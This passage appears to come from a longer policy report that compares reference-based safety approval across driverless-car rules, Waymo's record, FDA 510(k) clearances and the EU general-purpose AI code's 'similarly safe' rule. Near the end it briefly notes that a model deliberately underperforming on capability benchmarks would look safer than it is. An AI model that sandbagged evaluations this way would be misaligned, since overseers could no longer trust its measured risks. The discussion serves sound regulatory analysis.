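Regulation 157 specifies its reference driver's reaction time to the nearest hundredth of a second, whereas the new guidance lets the manufacturer choose much of what defines the reference driver. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement using quite different reference drivers, and the approval authority would have to judge whether each choice was reasonable. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete reference for lane-keeping systems, namely someone who drives well enough to start training as a driving examiner.

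### The British standard

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without those vehicles. The statement is still a draft, which the Department for Transport published for consultation in June 2026. The department plans to consult separately on how authorisation will work.

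The draft sets the standard at equivalence with careful and competent drivers, though the Act allows the government to set a higher one. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that adding requirements beyond the UN's would delay cars that could prevent injuries. When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that driverless cars could meet the proposed one.

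The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and decided against it. Great Britain has no large driverless fleet, so trials there won't produce enough data soon. Collision statistics also come too late to inform authorisation, because the government has to authorise the cars before they can build up a record.

The draft relies instead on ten principles, most of which describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic laws, responding to hazards early and interacting safely with emergency services. The department expects that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers. This is a bridge assumption, because an assessor can watch a car handle roadworks and ambulances correctly, but those observations alone don't show that it will do so on every road. The Act's duty to monitor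 the fleet and report on it every year gives the government a way to find out if the assumption was wrong.

### Why the new rules rely on a safety case

The 2026 instruments require a manufacturer to present a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also monitor its cars on the road and run a safety management system, a set of audited procedures for finding and dealing with hazards throughout the system's life. In March 2026, Japan's representative told the Forum that the drafts relied more on these three requirements than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*).

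The main reason is the range of situations a car can face. A regulator can write a braking formula for when another car cuts in, but there is no obvious formula for a ball rolling out between parked cars, or for a police officer waving traffic through a red light. A fixed list of tests would cover only a few such cases. The European Union gives a similar reason in its rules on automated driving, which supplement tests with the manufacturer's documentation because the systems are so complex.

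European authorities must approve a vehicle before it goes on sale, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley observes that a flexible safety case can fit both systems.

A safety case can also state premises that a behavioural test leaves unstated. If a manufacturer relies on simulated rain, for example, it has to show that the simulation is credible. It also has to define the conditions in which the system will operate, including road types, weather and speed limits. But failure is harder to recognise in a safety case. The draft Global Technical Regulation requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but it sets no quantitative performance requirements. A car that hits the other vehicle in the 25-metre cut-in has plainly failed Regulation 157, but two competent assessors could disagree about the same safety case.

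The rules also have to define which harms count. In May 2026, experts working on the drafts discussed whether "other road users" should include animals, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

### How many miles would be enough

Neither a safety case nor a list of behaviours directly measures how often a car hurts someone. To measure that, a company has to drive its cars a long way. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

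American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's deaths occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when $\lambda$ equals the human rate:

$$e^{-\lambda n}\le0.05$$

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}=\frac{3.00}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx275\text{ million miles}.$$

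A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would usually fail this test at the first attempt, because it would have only a 22% chance of completing the 275 million miles without a death.

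The company would also update its software many times over those years so, as with the retailer's hosted model, part of the good record would come from versions no longer in use.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, although their calculation is about deaths and assumes there were none. Waymo's main comparison uses injuries, which are much more common and so take fewer miles to measure. Waymo reports 841 (82%) fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

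The figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. Chance typically shifts a count of 185 by about 14, so it can't explain the gap. An error in the estimate for human drivers could explain some of it.

To get that figure, Waymo takes the average crash rate of human drivers in the areas where it operates and applies it to the distance its own cars drove. It counts every crash that involved one of its cars, whoever was at fault. An earlier edition of its safety page describes the benchmark as one for surface streets, which excludes freeways.

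The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, checked Waymo's record in a separate study. Companies and human drivers report crashes under different rules, so the researchers counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that the reduction was 81% for crashes with injuries, very close to Waymo's own figure.

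The advantage varied between cities. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, partly because the sample was small. Streetsblog USA adds that San Francisco's result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

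The IIHS researchers acknowledged two limitations of their study (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Robotaxis often drive empty, so they have fewer people in them to injure, which could exaggerate the reduction in injuries but not the reduction in crashes of all kinds. The study also included no freeway driving, although freeways account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police.

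A more basic problem for certification is that the legal standard is a competent and careful driver, not an average one. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading messages. Under the Department for Transport's draft, comparisons with human drivers should use data representing people who are unimpaired, undistracted and following the rules. Waymo's benchmark doesn't meet that condition, and a Streetsblog USA headline called the human bar "way too low".

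How much this matters depends on how much safer careful drivers are. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes becomes 64% if careful drivers have half the average crash rate, and 10% if they have a fifth of it. If their rate is below 18% of the average, Waymo's cars would be more dangerous than they are. Crash totals alone don't show how much safer careful drivers are. Waymo has also compared its system with an idealised human driver who never gets tired or distracted, a comparison closer to the legal standard.

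Waymo says that it judges whether its cars are ready for the road through its safety case. It describes its mileage data as "retrospective validation" and does not treat it as the reason for deployment. This seems right, since the miles did not exist when the first cars went out without drivers.

### The freeway bar

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The three cars failed together, as the retailer's copied employees would. On Interstate 280, another Waymo car appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November.

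The department called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department's stated reason, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, was that the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. Similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides elsewhere, its second halt of the year according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

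Waymo emphasised that the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The incidents therefore add nothing to the company's injury statistics. An injury count is the same whether a car stays out of a work zone or drives into one and, by luck, hits nobody.

### Parity overall and parity in each situation

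A driverless car has *outcome parity* with careful drivers if it causes no more harm than they would over all its driving. This is non-inferiority with a margin of zero. It has *case-by-case parity* if it does no worse than they would in each kind of situation. Let $w_c$ be the share of driving that takes place in situation $c$, and let $p_c$ and $q_c$ be the harm rates of the careful driver and the car in that situation. The two requirements are

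$$\text{outcome parity:}\quad\sum_c w_cq_c\le\sum_c w_cp_c$$

$$\text{case-by-case parity:}\quad q_c\le p_c\ \text{ for every } c.$$

Case-by-case parity implies outcome parity for any mixture of situations, whereas outcome parity applies only to the mixture that was measured. In an invented example, a fleet does 90% of its driving on city streets, where it has 2 crashes per million miles and careful drivers have 10. The rest is on freeways, where it has 6 and careful drivers have 3. The fleet has fewer crashes than careful drivers would on this mixture, but it would have more if it drove only on freeways.

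| Share of miles on freeways | Car, crashes per million miles | Careful driver, crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| 80% | 5.2 | 4.4 |

With the original mixture of roads, the car has 74% fewer crashes than the careful driver. If the company expands its freeway service until freeways make up 80% of the miles, the same car becomes more dangerous than the careful driver. This is the earlier problem of test inputs differing from deployment inputs, applied to roads instead of prompts.

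Regulation 157's formula is a case-by-case test, while Waymo's 82% is a comparison of outcomes. The British Act includes both ideas to some extent, since it calls for careful and competent driving as well as safer roads overall. The Department for Transport adds that the overall improvement should not make the roads less safe for any group of road users. Its document cites an earlier Waymo analysis of 56.7 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists. Breaking the results down by group of road user is a useful compromise, because a company can rarely collect enough crash data to compare every situation separately.

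Strict case-by-case parity is probably too demanding, because machines and people have different weaknesses. A car that prevents hundreds of injuries may still misjudge a puddle that any learner would recognise. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state highway safety offices, complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting a human driving record" that includes deaths on a large scale. On this view, reducing injuries is what matters. If a robotaxi replaces a drunk driver who would have hit someone, its occasional odd mistakes don't make that person any less safe. If a regulator takes the cars off the road because of those mistakes, and passengers go back to human drivers, more people may get hurt.

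This is a strong argument for keeping Waymo's cars on city streets, where most of the evidence comes from. It is weaker for freeways, because the IIHS study included none and Waymo described its benchmark as one for surface streets. A regulator can't infer from an 82% reduction elsewhere how often a car that enters a work zone at freeway speed will hit a worker. The California order applied only to freeways, so the state could keep the benefit that the data supported.

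Repeated errors can also justify action before anyone is hurt, even if only injuries matter. The construction-zone incidents continued after corrective action in the spring, which was evidence that Waymo had not yet fixed the cause. Each incident exposed workers to a risk that the company could reduce without giving up its advantage over human drivers.

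## Medical devices cleared by comparison with an earlier device

In the United States, a company can often sell a new medical device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the *predicate*, without directly proving that the new device is safe. The predicate serves as the reference for the new device, which is the candidate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs this route, known as 510(k) after a section of the law that created it. According to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, 98% of reviewed devices take this route.

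The route dates from 1976, when Congress divided devices into three classes by risk. Class III, the riskiest, includes pacemakers. A new Class III device normally needs *premarket approval*, for which the manufacturer has to give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Congress couldn't take every existing device off the market while the FDA reviewed them, so it let them stay. It also let competitors sell substantially equivalent devices without premarket approval, to keep the makers of existing devices from having a monopoly.

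### What the FDA compares

Under the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use*, the new device must have the same intended use as its predicate. If it also has the same technological characteristics, it is substantially equivalent. A device with a significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features can also qualify, but the manufacturer's information must demonstrate that it is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device, and it must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

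Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and a competitor develops a program that does this with a different algorithm. The intended use is the same but the technology differs, so the FDA may ask the competitor to test its program on X-rays with known diagnoses. If the competitor also wanted the program to decide which patients could go home, that would be a new intended use, and the older software could not serve as its predicate.

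The phrase "as safe and effective as" resembles non-inferiority, but the statute sets no margin. The statute also lets the FDA request only the minimum information it needs for the comparison, by the least burdensome means. Manufacturers usually describe the design and materials, often with laboratory tests, and can often leave out clinical trials.

The comparison is broader than behavioural equivalence. FDA guidance lists design, materials, chemical composition, manufacturing process and labelling alongside performance. This can help, because knowing how a device works makes it easier to predict what it will do outside the tests. If two catheters have the same shape and are made of the same plastic, a doctor has good reason to expect them to behave alike in a new patient. Similar design is much weaker evidence for neural networks, since two with the same architecture can behave very differently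 if their weights differ.

### Equivalence and safety

In 1982 the FDA found a Medtronic pacemaker lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart, substantially equivalent to leads already on sale. Lora Lohr received a pacemaker with one of these leads in 1987. The pacemaker failed in 1990 and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. She sued Medtronic for negligent design under Florida law, and the company replied that the FDA's finding amounted to a federal design requirement that overrode state law.

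The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). The Court quoted a lower court's remark that the process "is focused on equivalence, not safety", and observed that nobody had formally reviewed the lead's design for safety under the 1976 law. The FDA had warned Medtronic by letter that the agency's finding was not official approval, and that suggesting otherwise would be misleading. The Court also cited figures from 1987 showing that FDA staff spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 on a premarket approval.

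Some lawyers think the Court's description is out of date. An article on Mondaq calls it peculiar to say the FDA was not focusing on safety, and notes that other commentators point to amendments Congress passed in 1990. Those amendments let the FDA require clinical data when a technological difference might make a device less safe, but they also let manufacturers use devices cleared after 1976 as predicates. Manufacturers therefore no longer had to compare a new device directly with one from before the law.

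The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the 510(k) process. The resulting report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), concluded that the process could not become a real evaluation of safety while its standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device. Most chains of predicates go back to devices on sale before 1976, which nobody had systematically assessed individually. The report recommended that the FDA gather the information needed to design a replacement, and that Congress then enact one.

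The committee also found that in fiscal years 2005 to 2007, when the FDA reached a decision on a device with new technological characteristics, it judged the device substantially equivalent 99.5% of the time. This could mean that the test is undemanding, or that manufacturers rarely submit devices they expect to fail.

The FDA (2011) replied on 29 July 2011 that it did not think the 510(k) process should be eliminated but was open to proposals for improving it. Jeffrey Shuren, head of its device centre, said that American devices had a strong safety record and that the process had helped bring lower-risk devices to patients. It is still in use 15 years later.

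### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

DePuy's ASR XL was a hip implant with a metal ball that moved inside a metal cup. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its predicates, their predicates and so on through 95 devices and more than five decades. These devices included 52 different hip sockets or socket parts. The FDA classed metal-on-metal hips as high-risk, but a transitional rule from 1976 still allowed manufacturers to use the 510(k) route for them.

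DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) compares the company's original ASR hip system with another DePuy metal-on-metal cup, a competitor's hip system and a set of adapter sleeves. DePuy based the comparison on similarities in design, materials and intended use. The ASR ball came in diameters from 39 to 55 millimetres.

In 2008 DePuy applied to sell the ASR XL, with balls of 57 to 63 millimetres and matching larger cups. Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR XL MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2008), an online copy of the file with a summary, lists seven equivalent devices and no clinical data. DePuy wrote that the only changes were added cup sizes and minor revisions to the instructions and indications, and that the device raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness. The FDA cleared it on 2 July.

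Australia's joint registry reported in September that surgeons were having to replace the implant at a high rate. By 2010, the registry for England and Wales estimated that about 13% of patients with the implant needed further surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

Later evidence suggests that the comparison had a weakness, because conditions in the laboratory differed from those in use. FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* describes an analysis of more than 2,000 failed metal-on-metal hips from several manufacturers, which had worn more than the laboratory tests submitted for clearance had predicted. Heavy loading at the rim of the cup was one factor associated with greater wear, and the FDA has since helped to develop tests that simulate more extreme loads.

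Larger balls and wear at the joint between ball and stem were also associated with the problem. In its 2008 application, DePuy had presented larger sizes as a minor change and used separate predicates for parts that meet at that joint. Showing that each part resembles an older part doesn't show that the parts will work well together. But the analysis covered only failed implants, so it can't establish that either feature caused the ASR XL's high failure rate.

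### How small losses add up

Even if the first device in a chain is excellent, later ones can get steadily worse while passing every comparison. Suppose the original X-ray program has a sensitivity of 95%, which means that it finds 95 of every 100 collapsed lungs. Each new version may lose up to two percentage points compared with the version before it. If $s_0$ is the original sensitivity and $m$ is the permitted loss, the lowest sensitivity allowed after $k$ versions is

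$$s_k=s_0-km.$$

After five versions, this is $95-5\times2=85\%$. If every version is instead compared with the original, the sensitivity can never fall below 93%.

| Version | Minimum when compared with the previous version | Minimum when compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 93% | 93% |
| 2 | 91% | 93% |
| 3 | 89% | 93% |
| 4 | 87% | 93% |
| 5 | 85% | 93% |

If sensitivity falls ten points, from 95% to 85%, the number of missed cases triples. Among 10,000 patients with a collapsed lung, the original program misses 500 and the fifth version may miss 1,500.

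The harm-rate bound from the first section weakens in the same way, because total variation distances add up along a chain. Multiplicative tolerances compound, so if each version may cause 20% more harm than the last, the fifth successor may cause $1.2^5$, or about 2.5, times as much as the original.

This is the worst case, and versions that improve would cancel out some of the losses. But a manufacturer may accept a small loss every time, for example to make the program faster or cheaper to run. Researchers call gradual decline through a series of approvals *bio-creep*. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) reports simulations in which bio-creep occurred regularly when the approval policy had no guaranteed limit on errors. Two policies with such limits controlled it while still approving most useful changes.

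Statistical errors accumulate too. If each of five tests has a 5% chance of wrongly passing an unacceptable version, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong pass can reach 23%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that some procedures designed to control this error over a long series of updates work only if the distribution of patient data stays the same. A hospital that buys a new scanner or starts serving an older population breaks that assumption.

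### Fixed benchmarks and retired predicates

Comparing every version with the original stops the drift, provided the comparison uses current patients. The original might have had a sensitivity of 95% on scans from 2020 but perform differently on today's scans. This comparison is easier for software than for hip implants, because a manufacturer can keep the original program and run it on the same new scans as its successor.

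A fixed benchmark can also become too easy to meet. If version 3 reaches 98%, version 4 could fall to 93% and still pass. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each version with the best one so far, or by raising the minimum as the technology improves. Neither method helps if the original was never good enough, so someone still has to evaluate that original directly.

Another remedy is to stop manufacturers from using bad predicates. The statute excludes a predicate only if the FDA removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. A device that its maker recalls voluntarily can therefore remain a valid predicate. Rita Redberg, one of the researchers who traced the hip implant's ancestry, criticised this rule in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) and called for randomised trials of high-risk devices.

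Retiring a predicate prevents new devices from being cleared by comparison with it, but does not by itself take devices already cleared that way off the market. For metal-on-metal total hip replacements, however, the FDA has required premarket approval for both old and new models since May 2016, and it lists no approved models on the American market.

### AI devices

By March 2024, the FDA had authorised more than 878 Class II devices that use AI, according to *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (2025). Nearly all AI devices reach the market through 510(k). An AI device's predicate does not have to use AI if the intended use is the same and the new technology meets the two extra conditions.

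Many of these devices come with little public evidence from patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found reports of clinical performance studies for half of them at the time of authorisation. For another quarter, the manufacturer explicitly stated that there was no such study. Only 2% of the studies were randomised trials, and fewer than a third gave results by sex. Without those results, readers cannot tell whether a program that matches its predicate overall misses more disease in women.

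*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) matched AI devices to the FDA's recall records. According to the summary in *PROACTIVE-AI* (2026), devices without reported clinical validation had significantly more recalls per device, and the recalls tended to be larger. This is a reason to ask for clinical evidence, but it doesn't prove that the missing studies would have prevented the recalls, because companies that skip validation may also be careless in other ways. Publicly traded manufacturers also had more recalls, perhaps because their products are more widely used.

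*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which most recalls of high-risk devices involved products cleared through 510(k). This does not show that those products are more likely to fail. If most devices take that route, most recalls will involve it even when failure rates are equal. A fair comparison needs the number of devices on each route and how long they have been in use.

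### Updates agreed in advance

A manufacturer can retrain an AI program every month, but a significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new 510(k). To avoid a separate review each time, Congress authorised *predetermined change control plans* in 2022. In the plan, the manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new clearance.

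A plan for the X-ray program might allow retraining on images from new scanners as long as sensitivity stays above a stated minimum on a specified type of test set. It would not cover adding a second disease. The FDA judges the testing procedure once, and the manufacturer then applies it to later versions.

The choice of comparison matters even more when updates are frequent. With a two-point allowance against the previous version, 12 monthly updates could reduce sensitivity by 24 points in a year. A plan that compares each update with the cleared version, or with a fixed minimum, prevents these losses from accumulating. The law also provides some protection against losses accumulating from one product to the next, because a competitor can use as a predicate only the version that the FDA cleared, not a later version changed under the plan.

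Generative AI makes it harder to list the relevant changes and tests, because one model can answer many kinds of medical question. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that one option is to require some of them to demonstrate competence in their intended clinical task. That would test the device's own ability instead of relying on its resemblance to an older product. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

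### The case for keeping the route

Fully reviewing every device would be expensive. On the figures the Supreme Court cited, replacing a thousand 510(k) reviews with premarket approvals would take an extra 1.18 million hours, or nearly 600 people working full-time for a year. Manufacturers would also have to pay for more studies, and patients would wait longer for improvements. A clinical trial of a catheter with a slightly different handle would probably reveal very little that a comparison and some laboratory tests would not. Shapiro therefore defends substantial equivalence as the right approach for most devices.

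Some predicates also have good evidence behind them. The FDA can evaluate a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device directly, through *de novo* classification, and later devices can use it as their predicate. Equivalence to such a device is much better evidence of safety than equivalence to one that nobody assessed.

Defenders add that the most serious recalls are rare relative to the number of clearances. The Institute of Medicine agreed that there was no public-health crisis, but it considered recall data a poor measure of safety and found the available monitoring too weak to support confident conclusions. Recall classes run in the opposite order to device classes, so Class I recalls are the most serious. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) lists the hip implant's recall as Class II, so a count of Class I recalls would leave out the best-known failure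 of the 510(k) route.

The committee thought that long use in medical practice provided some confidence in older devices, even without formal evaluation. That is reasonable when the predicate has been in use long enough for its faults to appear. But DePuy used its original ASR hip as a predicate in 2008, less than three years after the FDA had cleared it, so there could not yet be a five-year failure rate for American patients.

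## The EU code's rule for models similar to a safe one

The European Union has a rule for AI models that works much like the FDA's route for medical devices. A developer that has fully assessed one model can release another with less outside scrutiny if the second is "similarly safe or safer". The rule is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025.

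The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop the most advanced models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are risks of large-scale harm from those models' capabilities. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

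Before releasing an advanced model, a signatory has to identify its systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. Every assessment must cover four risks: loss of human control over the model, harmful manipulation, large-scale cyber-attacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The signatory reports the results in a *Model Report* to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

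The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a company with three new models and one evaluation for each of the four risks would need 240 business days of testing, although teams could work in parallel. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) explains the rule using Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, listed from largest to smallest. If Anthropic shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it can concentrate most of its effort on Opus.

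The number of models that need assessing could also grow quickly. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years.

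### The conditions

Appendix 2 of the chapter treats each systemic risk separately. A model can be a *safe reference model* for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full assessment with acceptable results and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
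3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

A developer automatically meets the second condition for its own models. It also meets the condition for another company's model if it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Competitors rarely share that much, so the reference model will usually be one of the developer's own.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for the same risk if it meets three more conditions:

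1. After identifying the new model's risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant "light-weight" benchmark, within "a negligible margin of error".
3. The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

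The developer can ignore minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. But it has to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover uncertainties such as measurement error or missing information about the reference model.

The rule requires only that the new model be no more dangerous than the reference (non-inferiority), so the two may behave quite differently. The harm-rate bound doesn't apply because the rule doesn't limit the distance between the two models' outputs.

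As with medical devices, the developer has to consider how the two models were made as well as how they behave. But the third condition covers only known differences, and a developer that investigates less will know of fewer differences.

The chapter's glossary also limits such comparisons to a single version of each model, so a developer can't show that one version is safe and then use its record for another version without the safety filter.

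### What the developer no longer has to do

The status reduces a developer's duties in four ways:

- It doesn't have to have independent external evaluators test the model for the risk in question.
- It doesn't have to give such evaluators free access after release, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards.
- It doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report.
- If the model has the status for every identified risk, the developer doesn't have to update the report every six months.

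The last of these probably matters least, because the six-month duty applies only to a company's most capable models, and a smaller related model would rarely be among them.

These changes mainly reduce what outsiders can check. The developer still has to identify the model's risks, monitor the model after release and write a Model Report that justifies its use of the status. The chapter does not explicitly waive the developer's own detailed evaluations, although it says that companies need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. Campos may therefore overstate how much work developers will save when he says that they will have "very few specific things to do" for the smaller models.

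Exempting developers from external evaluation is questionable because an evaluator might notice a dangerous difference that the developer missed. The developer can avoid the evaluation by concluding that it knows of no such difference, and the AI Office doesn't have to agree first. The developer normally has to send the office its Model Report by the time the model goes on sale, whereas the FDA decides whether a device is substantially equivalent before the manufacturer can sell it.

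The chapter treats a shortage of external evaluators more cautiously. A developer that searches for qualified evaluators and finds none may proceed without them, but it must account for the resulting uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

### A large model and its smaller sibling

Suppose a company has fully assessed a large model and now wants to release a smaller one trained on similar data. It compares them on three benchmarks, with these invented results:

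| Benchmark | Questions or tasks | Large model | Small model | 90% interval for the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 400 | 71% | 58% | −18.5 to −7.5 |
| Laboratory protocols | 300 | 52% | 41% | −17.7 to −4.3 |
| Hacking | 100 | 44% | 47% | −8.6 to 14.6 |

The small model does clearly worse on the two biology benchmarks, so it meets the second condition for biological weapons. Its hacking score is three points higher, and whether that is "within a negligible margin of error" depends on how the company reads the phrase.

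On a lenient reading, the small model passes because chance could easily explain a three-point difference. This is an equality test, so the company would improve its chances of passing by using fewer tasks. On a strict reading, the company has to show that any real increase is negligible. The small model fails this test because the data are consistent with an increase of more than 14 points. The strict reading fits the required safety margin better, since uncertainty then counts against the new model. However, the company would need about 1,500 hacking tasks to narrow the interval to about three points either side, which is too many for a light-weight test.

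Some tolerance is necessary because even an exact copy of the large model would almost always score higher than the original on at least one of ten benchmarks. With random variation in each score and no ties, this would happen in about 999 of every 1,000 comparisons.

On the strict reading, the company can skip external evaluation for biological weapons but not for cyber-attacks. It is less clear whether the company can also skip the public summary. For six-monthly updates, the chapter says that a model must have the status "for each identified risk", but the exemption from publishing doesn't include those words. It would make little sense to let a company withhold a summary of cyber risks because its model has the status for biological weapons.

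The company also has to consider differences that the benchmarks don't measure. Suppose the large model runs only on the company's servers, behind a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions, but anyone can download the small one. Users could remove the small model's safeguards so that it answers every question. It may then be more dangerous than the large model, even though it scores 58% and the large one scores 71%. In that case, the company would fail the third condition.

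A model's price can also affect its risk. Suppose the large model finds a usable security flaw in 5% of attempts, at €10 per attempt, while the small one succeeds in 2% of attempts at €1 each. With €1,000, an attacker would find about five flaws using the large model and 20 using the small one, even though a benchmark that reports the success rate per attempt would make the small model look safer. The chapter lists scalability as a source of systemic risk, so the company should consider price under the third condition.

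### When the reference turns out to be unsafe

Suppose users get past the large model's safeguards and obtain serious help with a pathogen. If the large model no longer qualifies as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another reference for the small model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

The company may have to act before six months have passed. If a serious incident or near miss gives it reasonable grounds to think that its safety justification no longer holds, it has to reassess the model and update the Model Report within a reasonable time. This includes incidents involving a "similar model", which the glossary defines to include safe reference models. An incident with the large model could therefore require an early reassessment of the small one.

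American medical device law is weaker in this respect, because retiring a predicate does not by itself affect devices already cleared.

### Lower scores and dangerous tendencies

Treating a lower score as safer works reasonably well for dangerous knowledge, because a model that knows less virology can generally give less help to someone making a biological weapon. It works much less well for a model's tendencies. A model can be worse at hacking than its reference but more willing to hack someone without permission. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) explains the chapter's distinction between *capabilities*, what a model can do, and *propensities*, what it is likely to do in certain situations.

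The rule can give the wrong answer when applied literally to propensities. Suppose a benchmark measures how often models refuse requests for help with a cyber-attack, and the reference model refuses 95% of the time. A new model that refuses 99% of the time would fail because its score is higher, while one that refuses only 60% would pass. The drafters presumably had capability benchmarks in mind, since the exception for minor increases refers only to capabilities. But in that case, the third condition mostly covers propensities, and it only requires the developer to consider the differences it knows about.

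The chapter could instead require the new model to pass two sets of tests, scoring no higher than the reference model on dangerous capabilities and no worse on safe behaviour. The behaviour tests would be harder to build, because how a model behaves can depend heavily on the situation, and the developer would have to decide which situations to include.

Even for capabilities, a low score may only mean that someone tested the model badly. A developer could give the new model too little time or leave out a tool it needs, and a model that deliberately underperformed would also look safer. The chapter partly protects against this by requiring developers to run the benchmarks under its general rules for evaluations. Under those rules, they must use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's full abilities and minimise the risk of deception. These methods can include further training, better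 prompts and more computing time. The safeguard is useful, but the extra work conflicts with the purpose of a light-weight benchmark.

A lower capability score also gives the retailer little reason to trust its customer-service model. Smaller models often make more mistakes, and one too weak to plan a cyber-attack may still send refunds to the wrong people. The chapter's exemption covers systemic risks, so the retailer would need separate evidence about ordinary errors.

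### References without a full assessment
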